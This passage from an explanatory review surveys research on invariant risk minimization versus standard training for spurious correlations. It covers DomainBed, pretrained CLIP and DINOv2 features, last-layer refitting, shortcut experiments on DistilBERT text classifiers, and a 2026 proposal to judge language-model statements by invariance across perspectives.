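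These criticisms explain why DomainBed could not have shown much benefit from invariance methods, but they are not evidence that the methods work. Better targeted tests have given modest results. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shifts to clinical data and found that the methods beat ERM significantly only when the spurious correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance after it was flipped. Even then, the methods did much worse than an ideal model that ignored the correlation.

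The amount of training data also affects IRM's advantage over ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports tests on a version of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the label more reliably than in the original. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% in the new environment, ERM 69.0%, and a network that saw only greyscale images 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the figures were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%, so IRM's lead over ERM shrank from three points to one. The paper argues that invariance methods suit tasks with a few simple spurious signals that change a lot, such as colour, and have more difficulty with the many subtle changes in DomainBed's photographs.

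Choosing a method by its benchmark score is difficult even when the benchmark contains a spurious correlation. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the best method differs from one such benchmark to another, and that some of the benchmarks are not valid tests of these methods. A good result on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that a method will work well on a new dataset.

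### Large pretrained models

DomainBed's main results come from ResNet-50, a network that is small by current standards. Replacing this network improves accuracy far more than any of the training objectives did. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) used pretrained models to turn the PACS images into features, then trained a linear classifier on those features with ERM. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy over the four held-out styles.

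| Source of the features | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 87.6% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.1% |
| CLIP, base size (ViT-B/32) | 95.0% |
| CLIP, large (ViT-L/14) | 98.6% |

The paper's method gives the classifier information about the environment instead of removing that information. This helped most with mid-sized models. It made little difference with the largest CLIP model, which had little room to improve because its error rate was already 1.4%.

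Harder datasets leave more room for improvement. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports average accuracy over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet. With the stronger of two image encoders, CLIP scored 70.3% without further training and 74.3% after training with ERM. A method that merges models trained on the different environments reached 79.0%. The choice of method can therefore still matter with a large model, although merging models differs from enforcing an equipredictive representation.

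High scores on these datasets may be weak evidence of how well a model will perform in new environments, because a model trained on much of the web has probably already seen cartoons and sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn about this contamination in their paper *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. When they retrained CLIP only on natural images, its accuracy on images in other styles fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, according to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025).

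*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* also tried adversarial training, which makes the distribution of the features the same in every environment. Applied to CLIP in the usual way, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. A variant did better than ordinary fine-tuning by keeping information about the environment in the encoder and removing it only at the classification stage.

Pretraining on more data does not remove spurious correlations either, as the below-chance scores of the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues tested show.

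### Refitting only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious feature may still have learned the right one. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) examined the internal features of networks trained with ERM on data with spurious correlations. In one experiment, each input combined a "core" image, which determined the label, with a spurious one that usually matched it. Some networks got 0% of the examples right in their worst group, where the two images disagreed. Yet a linear classifier could identify the core image from those networks' internal features. On Waterbirds, networks trained on the biased pictures had learned the features of the birds almost as well as networks trained without the bias.

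This suggests a cheap remedy, called deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network by ERM.
2. Collect a small dataset in which the spurious correlation does not hold, for example with equal numbers of each bird on each background.
3. Freeze every layer except the last, and refit that layer on the small dataset.

The two-bit model of Colored MNIST shows why refitting can work. ERM gives shape a weight of 0.291 and colour 0.598. In data where colour agrees with the label half the time, the best weights are 0.5 and 0, so refitting on such data produces the invariant predictor. Refitting only has to change two weights, because both features are already available.

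*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) applied the same refitting to networks trained by ERM and by group DRO, after which the two kinds of network performed about equally well. Group DRO's usual advantage therefore comes mostly from how it weights the features in the last layer, not from learning better features.

This remedy is limited because, according to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ERM learns the core features well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones. If they are noisier, ERM training can make the features worse than they were after pretraining. The original Colored MNIST fails this condition, since shape (the core feature) disagrees with the label 25% of the time and colour (the spurious one) only 15% on average. *Freeze then Train* proposes freezing some of the pretrained features before training the rest.

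In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested refitting the last layer on medical data. Refitting could improve accuracy in the worst group, but the models remained susceptible to spurious correlations. It also requires a dataset without the correlation, so someone has to know what the correlation is. IRM needs only environment labels, so it may be able to replace the balanced dataset in the last step.

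### Shortcuts in text

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (November 2026), Grunenwald and colleagues use IRM in this way on text. They freeze DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model with 66 million parameters, and train only a linear classifier on the 768 numbers that DistilBERT produces for each text. ERM and IRMv1 train the same weights, so any difference between their results comes from the objective.

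They used three datasets: Amazon book reviews, labeled helpful or unhelpful; AG News articles on four topics; and descriptions of films from IMDB, labeled thriller or romance. In each dataset they created a misleading clue, or shortcut, in three ways:

- **The label produces the clue.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the" throughout the text. The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. They also flipped 20% of the training labels beforehand.
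- **A hidden variable influences both.** The hidden variable changed some of the labels, and the inserted word copied the variable with an error rate of 1% or 10% in training and 100% in the test.
- **Selection creates the correlation.** They inserted nothing and instead chose which texts to keep. For example, 70% or 90% of the training texts about films were long romances or short thrillers, while the test contained only short romances and long thrillers.

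The table shows test accuracy, with ERM first and IRM second.

| Source of the shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden variable | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM was ahead in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts from the training environments, where the shortcut still worked, it was 2.2 to 11.7 points behind. IRM succeeded with films even though Grunenwald and colleagues treat the genre as a cause of the text rather than an effect of it. They kept the two genres equally common in every environment. If the share of romances had varied, the relationship between text and genre would have varied too.

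The choice of penalty weight weakens this comparison. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 from four values by accuracy in the shifted environment, which would count as test validation in DomainBed. For shortcuts produced by the label or by selection, the other three values usually gave large gains too. For the hidden variable, the search results contradict the table above, because ERM beat IRM at every value of λ, on every dataset and at every level of label noise. With 20% of the labels flipped, ERM scored 81.4% on AG News in the search but 24.4% in the main results. Grunenwald and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy, so the gains for this mechanism are uncertain.

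### How much variation and noise IRM needs

Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the two training environments, keeping the average strength of the shortcut fixed. When the environments were identical, IRM did no better than ERM. Even a small difference was often enough for IRM to start ignoring the shortcut, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. The size of the datasets probably helped, since each training environment had about 40,000 Amazon reviews, enough to detect a one-percentage-point difference in how often a word matches the label.

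Changing the share of flipped labels had a larger effect. The table gives test accuracy on AG News when the label produces the shortcut, averaged over shortcut strengths.

| Training labels flipped | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| 10% | 64.5% | 78.2% |
| 20% | 41.0% | 80.2% |
| 25% | 30.9% | 80.5% |

When the topic labels are correct, the text predicts the topic so well that ERM relies little on the inserted word, and IRM's penalty only hurts accuracy. As more labels are wrong, the word becomes the better predictor of the training labels, and ERM's accuracy falls sharply. On the other two datasets, IRM beat ERM even without label noise, by 26 points on Amazon reviews and 17 on films. Helpfulness and genre are probably harder to predict from a text than its topic is. IRM is therefore most useful when the stable features are weak predictors, which is also why Colored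 MNIST has flipped labels.

### Professions and actors' names

Two further experiments used less artificial clues. The first drew on Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled by profession and gender. Each task was to distinguish a mostly male profession from a mostly female one. Grunenwald and colleagues resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels.

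Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. The gain was larger for pairs with similar biographies (from 28.3% to 72.3%) than for dissimilar ones (from 58.4% to 85.3%), presumably because models rely more on gender when the professions are hard to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to only 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

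The other experiment, mentioned earlier, replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's in 5% of the film reviews. In one training environment, Freeman always appeared in positive reviews and Sandler in negative ones; in the other, this was true 85% of the time. The test used three versions of each review.

| Version of the review | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
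| Name that fits the review | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Name that contradicts it | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy varied much less between versions than ERM's, but its overall accuracy was lower. The contradictory name lowered IRM's accuracy on negative reviews by 14.8 points, while the overcorrection mentioned earlier raised it on positive ones by 5.1. These effects partly cancel in the average, which therefore understates the model's sensitivity to names. With λ = 10, IRM's overall accuracy was about the same as ERM's, but names still had most of their effect. One penalty weight could not remove the influence of both names, possibly because DistilBERT had already learned different associations for them.

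### Natural genres as environments

Earlier studies of text found smaller benefits when they used existing sources as environments. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Grunenwald and colleagues report that IRM helped little in that study when the environments were natural genres of text. It helped more when the environments were designed to differ in how common a known bias was. Peyrard and colleagues (2022), who built an invariance objective for training language models, also found clearer benefits in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad, mixed collections of text.

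The theory predicts this, since two genres can differ in vocabulary, length and tone while a misleading word has the same relationship to the label in both. Environments built around a known bias avoid this problem, but someone must identify the bias first, as with last-layer refitting.

Freezing the language model may have helped IRM too. A two-class classifier with 768 weights cannot memorise 80,000 training texts with many wrong labels, so the penalty still has an effect. A fully trainable language model might fit every example, and the penalty would then have no effect. Grunenwald and colleagues leave that case for future work, along with comparisons to methods such as group DRO.

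### Judging a language model's statements by invariance

Lopez-Paz (2026) writes in *Against All Likelihood* that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited". One reason given is that a class label contains too little information to show how a model reached its answer. A language model can write out its reasoning. If that reasoning reflects how the model actually reached its answer, a reader could see, for example, that it called a bird a waterbird only because there was water in the picture.

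The essay, from December 2026, proposes using invariance to judge whether a statement is true. Language models learn to produce likely text, but a false statement becomes likely if the training data repeat it often enough. Lopez-Paz argues that a true statement should instead hold up across contexts, and treats each context as an environment. Given a question, the procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
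2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what is invariant across these answers, and use that as the final answer.
4. Optionally, train the model further on the question and the final answer.

For a list of symptoms, the model might take the perspectives of a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If their answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer. If it uses too many perspectives, the only answer they have in common can be an empty one.

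Unlike IRM, which compares predictions with known labels in each environment, this procedure has no labels and can only check whether answers agree. If a model had learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of France, it would probably answer "Berlin" whether it was playing a teacher, a journalist or a historian, and the error would pass as invariant. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. Comparing them can reveal answers that depend on how someone phrased the question, but exposing errors shared by the whole training corpus requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments.

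Lopez-Paz reports no experiments with this procedure. The closest tested methods ask a model the same question several times and check whether its answers agree. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that spurious correlations undermine detectors of false statements that rely on such consistency, on the model's confidence or on its internal signals. A model that has learned a false association can repeat it consistently. Changing the context might expose some of these errors, but only if the association is weaker in some contexts.
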